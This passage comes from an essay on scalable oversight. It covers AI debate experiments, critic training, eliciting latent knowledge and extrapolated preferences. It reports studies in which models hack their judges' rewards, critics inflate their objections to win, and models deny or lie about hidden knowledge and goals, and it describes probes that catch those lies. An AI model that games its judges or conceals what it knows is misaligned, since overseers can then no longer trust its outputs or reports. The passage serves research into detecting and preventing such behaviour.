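| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant but modest, since guessing would get 50% right. With only about a hundred people in each experiment, the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and for one adviser could be due to chance. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve the results.

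Debate helped AI judges less consistently. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though not statistically significantly. This inconsistency matters because people can't judge millions of training examples themselves.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the study, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic's argument to the solver's defence raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. Where the critic didn't help, judges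 tended to treat the criticism as testimony and summarise it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check both conditions before relying on debate.

The format may also need to suit the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

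Developers can also use debate as a source of reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and held up much better afterwards. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

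But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will probably end in judge-hacking. A debate about several thousand contracts might well need more than 150 words.

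The researchers noticed these failures because they had answer keys. If they had looked only at the rewards, the model that was fooling its judge would have seemed to be improving. No answer key exists for an option that nobody can understand. The judges in these experiments lacked knowledge or skill that somebody else had, so the results are better evidence about options that a particular judge doesn't understand than about options that nobody understands.

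### Drawing out what the model knows

Christiano and colleagues argue that even perfect explanations might not be enough. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI assistants honestly help people learn as much science as they can. Even then, training could produce knowledge using fewer resources than any process that makes it understandable. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.

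If the SmartVault's prediction model correctly predicts that a fake diamond will appear on camera, it must in some sense contain the information that the real one is gone. Getting this information directly from the model is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which reads the model's internal activity and answers questions, and to train it on cases where people are sure of the answer.

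But two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* translates the model's internal representation into human terms. For instance, if the model represents what is at each point in space, the translator would find the diamond among those points and report which room it is in. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

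| What happens | Camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber holds up an obvious photograph | A photograph | No | No |
| A robber fools the camera undetectably | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases, where the reporters agree. If the labellers make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better, because it copies the mistake.

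One fix is to have a person operate the vault, secretly trick the camera and then label the case. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and an observer thinks of three others, a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that checks all hundred flaws would pass, and would still miss a trick that depends on physics unknown to any human. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote the report, then held a prize competition for better ideas. The center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator's answers reflect differences that people miss. But a simulator can also vary its answers by picking at random among the explanations that fit the footage. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the center turned to detecting cases where a normal-looking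 prediction has an abnormal cause inside the model.

Experiments since 2021 have made progress on easier versions of this problem. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, recovered correct answers even when the model's written answers were wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The best method for eliciting the fact was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

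*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the vault problem. It used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One denial was true and the other was a lie, but nobody could have told the two transcripts apart by reading them. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) changed the training itself. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, they told a model during training how easily its grader could be swayed, then asked it to answer as if for a strict grader. The model checked simple sums, and the reward favoured agreeing with the user. It endorsed wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without descriptions of the grader, although three of the nine runs did not break the earlier habit of endorsing wrong sums.

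Tools that put a model's internal activity into words could make this easier, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that such a tool can learn to miss some of the information it is supposed to reveal.

These results are good evidence that models contain usable information that doesn't appear in their outputs. But in every case the researchers knew the hidden fact and could express it in ordinary words, so the results don't show whether a probe would work on knowledge people have no words for. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose internal concepts don't match human ones at all.

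A human simulator is also hard to catch, because it gives the answers people expect. One could test for it by training a reporter on labels from people who lack some knowledge, then asking it questions that better-informed people can settle. A reporter that repeats the first group's mistakes is probably a simulator. Passing would be weaker evidence that it isn't one, since the better-informed group is still human.

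The method also needs a question that makes sense to the people asking it, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" or "Could this family lose its home?" Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to such questions. They think this may be enough, because an AI system that reliably keeps people safe gives them time to become wiser and decide the harder questions later.

### What people would want if they understood more

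Some researchers propose that a system act on people's *extrapolated preferences*, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Conitzer's council tries to do this for the ants. He doubts that there is an answer to what the ants would want, because an ant that could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the council instead maximised ants' pleasure minus their pain, he thinks it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

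Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to avoid such a large leap. A person chooses which possible version of themselves tomorrow they would most trust to decide, asking plain questions such as whether that person has eaten and is safe. Tomorrow's person chooses the next one in the same way, until someone in the chain understands enough to judge the option. A person can also hand over to somebody wiser or to a machine. The AI system has to predict roughly where this chain leads, but in the meantime it mainly protects people and keeps their options open.

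For the contracts, this probably means not signing yet. Waiting works if the offer stays open, but it would not have saved the ants from the fungus. It also assumes that people can eventually learn what they need to know, or at least recognise someone who has. If their brains stay as they are, as Conitzer assumes, this assumption is the same disputed claim about assisted understanding.

The chain could also go wrong without anyone noticing. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement so well designed that five years later the viewer devotes their life to making paperclips, and sincerely endorses the choice. Nothing in those five years looks suspicious. They propose comparing many futures that seem equally good today. If the viewer loves paperclips in only one of them, the viewer's judgement in that future deserves little trust. This comparison requires the system to answer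 questions about what would have happened otherwise, which they say may remain an open problem.

The same comparison can reveal a more general failure. If equally reasonable ways of extrapolating a family's wishes lead to different verdicts on the contracts, the family's present values don't settle the matter. Hart thought people settle such cases by choosing, as with the toy car in the park, but nobody can make an informed choice about something they don't understand.

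Conitzer argues that moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong, matters here. If it is true, the council's question may have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what ants can understand, and a superintelligent system is more likely than people to find it. People might then feel more comfortable leaving the decision to the system. If moral realism is false, there are no such facts to guide the system in cases that human instructions don't cover, so unintended results are harder to avoid.

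Even if moral realism is true, the system has to be inclined to act on what it finds, and people have to want what is right more than what is good for them. Conitzer imagines that the right thing turns out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. On a smaller scale, a family that asked for a lower heating bill might learn that it should give away most of its money.
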